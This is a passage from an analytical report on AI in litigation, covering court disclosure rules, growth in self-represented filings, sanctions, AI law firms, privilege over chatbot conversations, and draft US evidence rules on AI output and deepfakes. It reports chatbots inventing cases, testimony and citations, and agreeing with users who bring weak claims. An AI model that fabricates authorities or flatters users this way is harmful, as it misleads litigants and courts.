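Canada's Federal Court relies on disclosure instead. Its notice *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (Federal Court, 2024), updated in May 2024, applies to lawyers and self-represented litigants. They must declare their use of AI when it has acted like "a co-author". They need not declare AI that only suggests changes or criticises a human's draft, if a person considers the suggestions and makes any changes by hand. A lawyer who takes over a case must make best efforts to find out whether AI wrote the earlier filings.

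The court covered everyone because the judges thought it unfair to impose extra AI obligations only on people without lawyers, even though lawyers already owe the court professional duties that self-represented litigants do not. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since September, has a different scope. It deals with content that AI "created or materially changed", so it covers some editing as well as drafting.

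New South Wales requires AI-assisted arguments to be verified and bans the use of AI for most witness evidence. The current text of its practice note, SC Gen 23, took effect on 3 February 2025 (NSW Government Gazette, 2025). The Local Court of New South Wales (2026) adopted the note from January 2026, along with any future amendments. In *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, Chief Justice Bell (2025) had already invited lawyers to comment on the note, but the note was still on the Law Society's list in May.

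### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of disclosure want the other side to know when to check a filing more closely. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the Canadian court's technology committee, said in a video for lawyers that "most of the checking, we hope, is going to be done by counsel" (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). A declaration gives an opponent a reason to spend a client's money looking up routine citations. The rule can also warn people who do not know that chatbots invent cases. Stephen Aarons, who trusted ChatGPT in the New Mexico murder appeal, might have reconsidered if a court form had told him to check its output.

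Critics answer that lawyers already have to check what they file. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no cogent reason for a declaration when a human has verified the content. The Bar Council (2026), which represents barristers in England and Wales, considers existing professional standards robust enough. This argument is strong for lawyers, because judges have repeatedly punished them without any special AI rule, but weaker for self-represented litigants, who may never have heard of those duties.

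Defining AI is also difficult, and will probably get harder. The Civil Justice Council warned that it may soon be hard to tell when someone has used AI, because legal software increasingly has it built in. Members of its working group disagreed about whether rules should cover AI research software. Diner said that the Canadian notice did not apply to legal research software, but also that a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare its use, even after verifying the cases. Many research products now contain generative AI, so a lawyer using one could reasonably read his advice as requiring a declaration or as not requiring one.

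Disclosure may also prejudice a judge or invite an attack from the opponent. A lawyer who discloses using AI attracts more suspicion than one who uses the same tool with equal care but doesn't disclose it. Canada's Federal Court tried to remove this concern in its May 2024 update by promising that a declaration would not, by itself, count against anyone. The court could not promise that opponents would treat declarations the same way, and their extra scrutiny is part of the rule's purpose.

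### What the evidence shows

The best available evidence on compliance comes from that Canadian court, and it is discouraging. In November 2024, more than ten months after the first notice, Diner said the court had received only two declarations. The court expected 24,000 cases that year, so if parties had used AI to generate text in just 1% of them, it should have received about 200 declarations by then. Diner was certain that more than two cases had involved AI, and Chief Justice Paul Crampton also acknowledged that there had been few declarations.

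Some filers had probably never heard of the notice, and others may have misunderstood it or feared the consequences of admitting AI use. The promise of neutrality, then six months old, had evidently persuaded few people. These figures come from one court and are two years old, so compliance may have improved since, especially after the judges' videos. But they show that a mandatory rule can have almost no compliance when breaches are hard to detect.

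No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces false citations. Researchers could test this in Florida, where some circuits had disclosure or certification orders before 15 June 2026 and others did not. All of the state's circuits have had the same rule since then, so a study could compare filings from the two groups before and after that date.

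## Arguing with AI and no lawyer

Self-represented litigants who use AI often have nobody except the model to ask whether their claim is any good.

Suppose the former employee who sued too late could not find a lawyer. She tells a chatbot how she was fired, and it suggests a legal claim and drafts the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. When the employer asks the judge to dismiss the case, she uploads the motion and asks the chatbot to draft a reply. If she loses, she can have a draft appeal the same evening. A lawyer would probably have asked for the dates at the first meeting and told her the deadline had passed. A chatbot may do that too, but if she leaves out the dates or insists on going ahead, it will probably write the complaint anyway.

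Lawyers also turn away people whose claims deserve a hearing. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Some did not want to take on opponents with far more resources. Zhong and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025. He has since used AI to look for errors in the universities' briefs and to answer a threat that he would have to pay their legal fees. In the summer of 2026 he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

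### The rise in lawsuits

The best figures on volume come from the US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts civil cases involving self-represented litigants, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The courts received an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. These cases made up about 11% of filings for two decades and 16.8% in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May, on course to exceed 2025.

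AI probably explains much of this rise, though nobody has proved it. Shah and Levy found that the growth was concentrated in fields where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with little in complex fields such as patents. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from before ChatGPT. In a sample of complaints (including lawyers' complaints), a commercial AI detector flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

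Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no one has shown that AI leads people to file lawsuits they would not otherwise have filed. Self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* attributes the recent rise to growing household debt and the retreat in 2025 of federal agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf.

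Debt explains the increase poorly. People who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants, but Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If hardship were driving the increase, that share should have risen. The loss of federal enforcement may explain part of the jump in 2025, but filings were already climbing in 2024.

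State courts handle more than 90% of US civil cases, but much less is known about AI use there. In the Stanford study of California lawsuits, one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimates by comparing filings with known AI hallucinations against filings from before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy ran a simpler check on 800 complaints from before 2023, and their detector wrongly flagged only one. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain their results, but the check did not measure how much AI-written text the detector missed.

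### Whether the new litigants do better

Cohen-Sasson used sentence length, vocabulary and word variety to look for an AI-like style in self-represented plaintiffs' complaints. The table compares complaints filed after ChatGPT's release in two broad fields, civil rights and other statutory claims, and leaves out those written on the courts' standard forms. The last three rows cover only cases that have ended.

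| | AI-like style | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiffs appearing in the sample for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Cases that judges dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff wins, among judgments for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The complaints with an AI-like style look more like a lawyer's work but fail more often and earlier. The difference in win rates means little, because 6.4% is only three wins out of 47. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it does not show that using AI weakens a case. People with poor claims may be more likely to rely on a chatbot, and some people write in an AI-like style without one.

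Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that two filters used to keep weak cases out of court. Drafting a complaint took a lot of work, and a lawyer might warn a would-be plaintiff that the case was weak. A chatbot does the drafting and tends to agree with its user. This explanation is plausible, but lawyers also turn down cases because the client cannot pay or the opponent is rich, so the old filters kept out some good claims too.

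Shah and Levy found little change in results across all self-represented cases that ended within six months. Judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

A similar share of cases settle, but many more people are suing, so the number of cases that settled within six months of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. This is the best evidence of a real gain in access to justice, since a plaintiff who settles usually gets something. But the figures do not show how much these plaintiffs received, or how many would have sued without AI.

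### The cost to courts and opponents

Self-represented cases take about as long to finish as they did before ChatGPT, but more happens in each one. Courts record every filing, order and hearing as a docket entry. Shah and Levy found that the average self-represented case produced 16.9 entries in its first six months before ChatGPT and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Because the number of these cases also grew, their total entries per court rose 158%. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so self-represented litigants are not the only ones adding to judges' work.

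Researchers have measured the number of these filings better than their length. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six "very lengthy" amended complaints that he believed AI had helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

Opponents pay for much of the extra work. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* described getting responses to her side's filings "within an hour". If her client's lawyers charge $300 an hour and need five hours to read and answer each response, a document that took minutes to produce costs the client $1,500. Attorneys for mortgage companies report fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments throughout a recent wave of AI-generated lawsuits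 (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*).

Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden, and points out that debt collectors can also use AI to file in bulk. The objection has merit, because courts exist to hear claims, and many debt collectors win only because the defendant never responds. AI could also help courts protect those defendants. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* reports that a Stanford team is developing a tool for the Los Angeles courts that would review requests for default judgments in debt cases.

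### How judges treat their mistakes

Self-represented litigants make the same promise as lawyers when they sign a filing. But judges read their papers generously, often overlooking technical defects, and many give only a warning for a first AI error. Some litigants did not know they needed to check the AI's output. Nicole Silverberg, who was suing her former landlord in Las Vegas, cited non-existent cases after using ChatGPT and Grok. "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first," she told Reuters, as quoted in DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*.

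Professional discipline works by threatening a lawyer's licence, so it does not apply to people like Silverberg. Courts can fine them, but judges rarely do, and many could not pay. Bloomberg Government counted at least 24 self-represented litigants fined in the United States by March 2026. Even if that number had doubled by October, it would be about 5% of the 885 US database entries that Vaquill attributed to such litigants.

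Three orders show how far judges will go:

- **Costs.** In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeal court found that 22 of the 24 cases in Jonathan Karlen's brief were fake. It dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees. Karlen blamed an online consultant he had hired to write the brief.
- **A fine.** In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade* (2025), a Quebec judge fined Jean Laprade, a 74-year-old man representing himself, C$5,000 for relying on authorities that AI had invented.
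- **Dismissal.** A man in Minnesota refiled a lawsuit that Judge Patrick Schiltz had already dismissed. DK Law reports that he added 50 documents, including a "Case Law Synthesis" that ChatGPT and Claude had helped him write. Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling.

That last plaintiff's extra documents apparently did not help him, but Schiltz still had to deal with them. In dismissing a self-represented litigant's suit, Schiltz wrote that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court", according to Law360 Pulse. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned in October 2026 that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026).

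A judge who strikes a bad filing may soon receive another, because a chatbot can produce almost at once a replacement that used to take days to write. A page limit works better because it reduces the reading for everyone, and an honest litigant can easily meet it by using the same chatbot to shorten a brief in seconds. Judges in the United States and elsewhere can also require people who keep filing abusive papers to get permission before filing anything new. The opponent then doesn't have to pay for a reply unless the judge allows the filing. This requirement can also keep out a good claim, so judges generally reserve it for people with a record of abuse.

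### The avatar in a New York courtroom

Jerome Dewald tried to have AI speak for him as well as write. Dewald, then 74, was appealing in an employment dispute without a lawyer, and the New York appeal court had given him permission to play a video of his argument. When the video started on 26 March 2025, a younger man in a smart shirt and sweater addressed the judges. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was Dewald's lawyer. Dewald said he had generated the man, who was not a real person.

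Manzanet-Daniels had the video turned off within seconds and told Dewald she did not appreciate being misled. He then argued for himself and later sent the court an apology. He had hoped the avatar would present his case better than he could, since he tended to mumble and stumble over his words.

The judges objected mainly to the lack of warning. A person who struggles to speak might have a good reason to use a synthetic voice, and the court had already agreed to a recording. But judges can't question a recording, whether or not it was made with AI.

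### Garfield, an AI law firm with a licence

The English firm Garfield uses AI to do much of a debt-recovery lawyer's work under professional rules, helping businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in May 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* reports that Garfield has handled 600 claims worth just over half a million pounds. That averages less than £1,000 per claim, a sum few people would pay a traditional lawyer to pursue.

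Its first reported trial win came on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said that a hospitality business owed her about £7,000. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*, the business had a traditional law firm throughout. The work on Taquidir's side divided as follows:

| Garfield's AI system | People |
|---|---|
| Letters demanding payment before the lawsuit | Taquidir gave the instructions |
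| The court claim and the response to a counterclaim | Dominic Li, a junior barrister, joined shortly before the trial |
| Four witness statements and the bundles of documents for trial | A judge heard the case for three hours and decided it |

The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. LawFuel puts her legal spending at roughly £400. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, claims this was the first court win anywhere by an AI-powered law firm.

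The case shows that AI can prepare a contested small claim well enough for a barrister to win it. But one win is little evidence of how often Garfield's clients succeed, and an unpaid invoice is among the easier kinds of claim to prove. When the regulator authorised the firm, it also kept the system from proposing case law, the task on which chatbots have caused the most trouble. It explained that the system needed the client's approval for each step and that named solicitors would remain accountable for its output.

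The four witness statements could become a problem if the rule-makers apply the Civil Justice Council's proposed witness declaration to small claims. Garfield may then have to show that its system only arranged what the witnesses had said.

### Who answers for a chatbot's legal advice

US states forbid anyone without a licence from practising law. Definitions of legal practice vary, but publishing a general guide to small claims is usually lawful, while telling a particular person what to argue and drafting it for them may not be. A chatbot gives both general guidance and personal advice, often in the same conversation. England is less restrictive in that anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct a lawsuit for someone else, which is why Garfield needed its licence.

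These rules exist partly so that clients have someone to hold responsible. If Garfield makes a costly mistake, its client can complain to a regulator or sue the firm, which must carry insurance. If a general chatbot invents a case, the litigant who files it answers to the judge, and it is much less clear whether the developer is liable to anyone.

The American insurer Nippon Life is testing that question in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and it wants OpenAI to pay for the work of answering her filings. Lawmakers in New York have considered a bill that would make chatbot operators liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give. Consumer protection law already covers some cases. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay,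 which had advertised a "robot lawyer", pay $193,000 over claims it had never properly tested.

If developers become liable for every piece of legal advice, they may make their chatbots refuse to give any. That would prevent many false citations but also remove the only help some people can get. Stanford Law School quotes one expert who argues that policymakers should consider what help people would otherwise have, which is often none. Making developers liable when they advertise a tool as fit for court, or fail to warn users about invented cases, would target the worst harms without blocking ordinary help.

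### Whether the other side can read the chats

In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of New York decided that a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude were not private in the way that conversations with a lawyer normally are. He believed it was the first US ruling on the question. The government had accused the defendant, Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to outline his possible defences, without being asked to by his lawyers. Federal agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home.

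Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and because its privacy policy allowed its developer, Anthropic, to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but sharing an unprivileged document with a lawyer does not make it privileged. Rakoff also held that Heppner gave up any privilege over information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude.

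Heppner also relied on the work product rule, but Rakoff read that rule as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including whether a lawyer's own chats are protected and whether a non-public AI tool would change the result.

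A federal court in Michigan had reached a different result a week earlier in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and the court refused to give the employer she was suing her ChatGPT material. It treated the material as work product, which generally loses its protection when revealed to an opponent, and it regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person to whom she had revealed anything. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* argues instead that a chatbot takes part in a conversation, so Rakoff seems to have been right about privilege.

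The rulings can be reconciled. The federal civil rule on work product covers documents prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, and a self-represented litigant does the lawyer's job. If the rule protected only lawyers' thinking, people without lawyers would have no protection, while their opponents' lawyers could plan in private. The combined result is still odd, because a person who has a lawyer but consults Claude on their own may be unable to keep those chats private, even though a person with no lawyer may be able to.

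The immigration tribunal's decision in *Munir* contained the first published comments by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI, according to Slaughter and May. The tribunal warned that uploading confidential documents to an open AI tool puts them in the public domain and so gives up privilege. It also said that lawyers who do this should report it to the data protection regulator.

Privacy matters because preparing a case well involves asking questions whose answers may be unwelcome. The late-filing employee would benefit from asking a chatbot where her case is weakest, and the answer might persuade her to settle or drop it. If her former employer could read that exchange, she would have good reason not to ask, and she might then present a worse case in court.

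But the chat is also the best record of how her argument was made. It would show whether she asked for a real case or an invented one, and whether the chatbot's replies included a warning about the deadline or advice to check the citations. A judge deciding between a warning and a fine would want to know this. Courts can usually leave a client's conversations with a human lawyer private because the lawyer has sworn duties and a licence at stake. A chatbot has neither, so the argument for looking at the record is stronger.

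A judge could privately read the relevant part of a litigant's chat with an AI, and only after finding a false citation. US judges already inspect disputed documents privately before deciding whether the other side may see them. The litigant could prepare frankly, knowing that the opponent would not see her doubts, and the judge could still find out where an invented case came from. But this review would take judges' time and depend on the litigant having kept the whole conversation.

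## AI output and suspected deepfakes as evidence

A judge who doubts a brief can look up the cases it cites. Evidence is harder to check because often nothing else records what happened. Anyone could check the testimony that ChatGPT invented in the New Mexico murder appeal against the trial record, but a recording of a private conversation may be the only record of what was said.

The judge's task depends on how the AI material is used. If prosecutors openly offer a face recognition program's conclusion that the man on a shop's camera is the defendant, the judge has to decide whether the program is reliable. If someone passes off a deepfake, such as a cloned voice, as a real phone call, the judge has to decide whether the recording is genuine. Some AI material is not offered as proof of anything. At a sentencing in Arizona, a dead man's family played a video in which an AI version of him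 forgave his killer. Everyone knew the video was artificial, so the later dispute was about whether it should have influenced the judge at all.

### Reliability and authenticity

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert testimony in US federal courts. Experts may give opinions, while ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw or heard. The party calling an expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury and the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* test, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision that told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone had tested the method and how often it went wrong.

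To authenticate an item under Rule 901, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. One witness is usually enough, such as someone who recognises the voice on a recording.

A judge who thinks a recording has a 30% chance of being genuine should still let the jury hear it if a sensible juror could believe the witness who vouches for it. But if the judge thought an expert's method had a 30% chance of being reliable, Rule 702 would require the judge to exclude the expert's opinion. The low threshold for recordings was easier to defend when a convincing fake took skill and money to make.

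### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI since 2023. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, described a way around Rule 702. An expert who relies on an AI system has to satisfy that rule. But a party could instead call a technician who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works, or file the output with a written certificate, which the rules allow for some computer records. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to either approach because neither involves an expert opinion, so a party with a weak system could do better without an expert.

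The committee discussed Cellebrite, a product investigators use to copy data from phones. A plain copy of the phone's messages may need no expert. If software analyzes the messages and identifies the owner's key contact in a drug ring, it is doing what an analyst would do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, pointed out that a judge could currently admit that conclusion through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability.

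Proposed Rule 707, which the committee published for comment in August 2025, would close the gap. *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that the rule would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

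### Why the first draft stalled

The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Read literally, it could include faxes, emails and a plain copy of a phone's data, none of which contains anything like an expert's opinion.

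Others thought the rule might backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A lawyer could read the rule's list of conditions for admitting AI output without an expert as permission to try it. Some also objected to borrowing a test written for people. One comment, quoted in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), asked for a rule "custom-made for its purpose". Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, answered that an expert who used AI would then have to meet two different standards for the same opinion.

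The Justice Department opposed any version of the rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that Rule 611, which lets judges control how parties present evidence, already allows them to demand an expert. She also said that the problem had yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both offices have an interest, since prosecutors would have to meet the new test and defendants would benefit from it. But Rule 611 only partly solves the problem, because it doesn't require judges to demand an expert, and a judge who doesn't notice that a printout contains an opinion will not ask for one.

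### The May 2026 redraft

The committee's revised text replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and copies Rule 702's four requirements into the new rule so that readers don't have to look them up. It makes three other important changes.

The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Capra had also drafted two stricter versions, one that always required an expert to satisfy the judge and another that required one in front of the jury as well. Members preferred the more flexible compromise because some AI systems may become well enough tested that an expert adds little.

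The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice, so the opponent has time to examine the system or hire an expert. The rule no longer exempts simple instruments. It instead exempts facts that judges may accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them, such as a driving distance from Google Maps. Shapiro objected that the new exemption depends too much on the individual judge.

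The definition of AI comes from a 2020 federal statute and covers a machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This could describe much software that nobody called AI when it was written, so the redraft may still be too broad. The Justice Department uses a different definition, and Shapiro warned that many tools combine AI with older technology. A court might have to work out which part of a program produced a result before knowing which rule applied.

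### When the human expert relies on AI

Those who want an expert in every case assume that a qualified person will notice the AI's mistakes. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal case in Minnesota, shows the risk of relying too heavily on that assumption. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes intended to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation.

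The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for another. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and he explained that the model had filled in placeholders he had left for sources he meant to add. The challengers' lawyers discovered the errors, and the attorney general's office said it had not known about them. Judge Laura Provinzino did not question Hancock's expertise, but she could no longer trust the declaration, which he had signed under penalty of perjury. She excluded all of it and refused to let the state file a corrected version.

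Rule 707 would not have applied, because the state offered a human expert's opinion. Hancock could have found the errors in minutes, and was unusually well qualified to know that he should look. His signature did give the judge someone to hold responsible afterwards. Provinzino also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result. The English proposals on expert declarations also address experts' use of AI.

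### Substitutes for cross-examination

Hancock could at least have answered questions about his work. Common-law courts rely heavily on cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions a witness to expose mistakes, gaps and lies. The rule against hearsay generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true, mainly because the person who made the statement is not there to be cross-examined.

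A lawyer cannot cross-examine an AI process. A chatbot will respond if asked why it reached a conclusion, but its explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Furman and the committee therefore concluded that applying the hearsay rule would solve little, and treated the problem as one of reliability. The note to the redrafted Rule 707 suggests what judges should examine in place of a witness.

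One substitute is a validation study, which tests the system on examples with known answers and counts its errors. The study has to resemble how the system was used in the case. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10,000 comparisons. If police compare an image from a shop's camera with one suspect's photograph, a match is strong evidence. But if they search a database of two million faces, they should expect about 200 false matches, so a match by itself proves very little. An error rate measured on clear passport photographs may also be far too low for a dark, blurry image. For similar reasons, the committee's note tells judges to ask whether the system's training data is representative of the people involved in the case.

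The judge should also consider whether people outside the company that built the system have evaluated it, and whether the opponent can get access to it, for instance through a research licence. With access, the opponent can run the program on the same face a thousand times, changing the lighting or angle each time, and its earlier answers won't influence later ones. A lawyer can't do this with a human witness, who remembers earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them. Without access, the opponent has to rely on the developer's account of how the program performs.

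The note directs judges to assess auditability by looking at which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If the developer has replaced the model since the police used it, a test of the new version may reveal little about the old one. The opponent should also learn as much about how and why the process works as the rules would require a human expert to disclose.

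The committee thought that judges should usually exclude a system's output when nobody can explain how it was reached, but that an expert could still make it admissible by describing how the developers trained the system and producing validation studies that show a low error rate. This seems right. People cannot fully explain how they recognise a face either, and a well-designed test of how often they are wrong is more useful than their explanation.

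These substitutes work better for the judge before trial than for the jury. Under the redraft, an expert might satisfy the judge and then never appear before the jury, which would see only the output. The opponent could call its own expert, introduce the system's error rates or show that the system had given inconsistent answers, but all of these cost money. The committee also suggested that judges tell jurors not to assume that something is reliable because a machine produced it. That warning is sensible, but jurors would still not know how likely the particular result is to be wrong.

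### A fake witness in California

A reliability test doesn't help when a party hides its use of AI. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in a California state court, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that appeared to show a witness giving testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat and disjointed, her face was blurred, and her expressions repeated every few seconds. The same person appeared in another exhibit that seemed genuine, so Kolakowski could compare the two.

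The judge concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it. She refused in November.

The case is good evidence that people will submit deepfakes. But the judge caught this one by watching it and noticing defects that better software removes, so her success is poor evidence that judges can spot deepfakes in general. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have both warned of the difficulties deepfakes pose for US courts. Capra told the committee that even the companies that build these tools cannot find a reliable detector.

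### Draft Rule 901(c) in two steps

The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would raise the standard of proof for suspected deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If the challenger didn't present enough evidence, the usual low threshold would apply.

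Suppose the former employee from the earlier example had sued in time. She says her manager told her at a meeting that the company wanted younger staff, and she offers a 40-second recording of the remark. The manager denies saying it, and the employer says she cloned his voice.

Under current Rule 901, she can testify that she made the recording and recognises the voice. That is enough to put the recording before the jury, even if the employer has good reasons to doubt it.

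Under the draft, the employer would have to present evidence first. It could not rely on the accusation alone or on general evidence that voice cloning is cheap. It produces the manager's sworn denial, data showing that the file dates from nine days after the meeting, and an analyst's report that the background noise repeats every four seconds. A reasonable person could conclude from this evidence that the recording is fake.

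The employee must now persuade the judge. Recognising the voice will no longer be enough, because she could be honestly mistaken, and here she may be lying. She brings the phone and a backup from the day of the meeting, and explains that the later date is when she copied the file to her laptop. A friend produces a text message from that evening in which the employee quoted the remark. If the judge now puts the chance that the recording is authentic at 70%, the jury hears it, and the employer can still argue that it is fake. At 45%, the jury never hears it, though under the current rule it probably would have.

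The draft could also exclude genuine recordings. If the employee had lost her phone and had only a copy that a friend forwarded, she might not be able to answer the analyst's report. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes the problem as "whoever holds its history wins". The party holding that history will often be a company with archived files and an IT department.

Much depends on how little evidence a challenger needs. Furman suggested that a defendant might shift the burden with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the government's video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If judges usually do, the requirement will filter out few challenges, since most defendants could sign such a statement, though lying in it would be perjury. If judges want more, they face Shapiro's question of how anyone can show that an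 undetectable fake is fake. Capra proposed looking beyond the recording to its origin on a particular device or its place among other files, as the employer did with the date. This will work better against careless forgers than careful ones.

### Whether courts need the rule yet

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges about deepfake challenges. About 45% responded, and only 15 of those 931 judges (1.6%) had encountered one. Most of the others (82%) said they would require some initial showing before looking into a claim of fabrication, as the draft would. A narrow majority of them also wanted the rules amended.

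The survey counted challenges, so it would miss a deepfake that fooled everyone but include a genuine recording falsely called fake. Federal courts may also be the wrong place to look first, since Furman thought the issue might arise more in state courts, for example in family cases. Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

In one response, a judge described a confidential informant in Texas who gave the government fabricated recordings convincing enough to get another person indicted. According to Brinsa, the government later dropped the case against that person without explanation, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. No one has shown that AI made the recordings, but the incident weakens one committee member's argument that the threat of prosecution will keep most fakes out of court.

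Opponents of the draft had better arguments. Judges have long handled forged signatures and edited photographs, sometimes with the help of experts, and nobody thought those required a special standard. Shapiro predicted that a special procedure would encourage lawyers to allege deepfakes, and that a defendant might do so at the last minute and force prosecutors to stop a trial while they found an expert. The draft requires notice before trial, but she doubted that judges would enforce that requirement against criminal defendants.

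Supporters answered that current law gives judges too little power even when they share the challenger's suspicion. Courts have also reached inconsistent results. A federal court in Virginia let a witness's testimony authenticate a video despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. A New York appeals court excluded a video as insufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making parties prove their evidence was not fake. Capra believed the draft would have changed both results. This is a reasonable argument for a rule, but it rests on only two cases.

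### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people caught on genuine recordings, because the more the public knows about fake videos, the easier it is to dismiss a real one. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. In one criminal case the committee discussed, a defendant claimed that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court let the jury decide how much weight to give the video.

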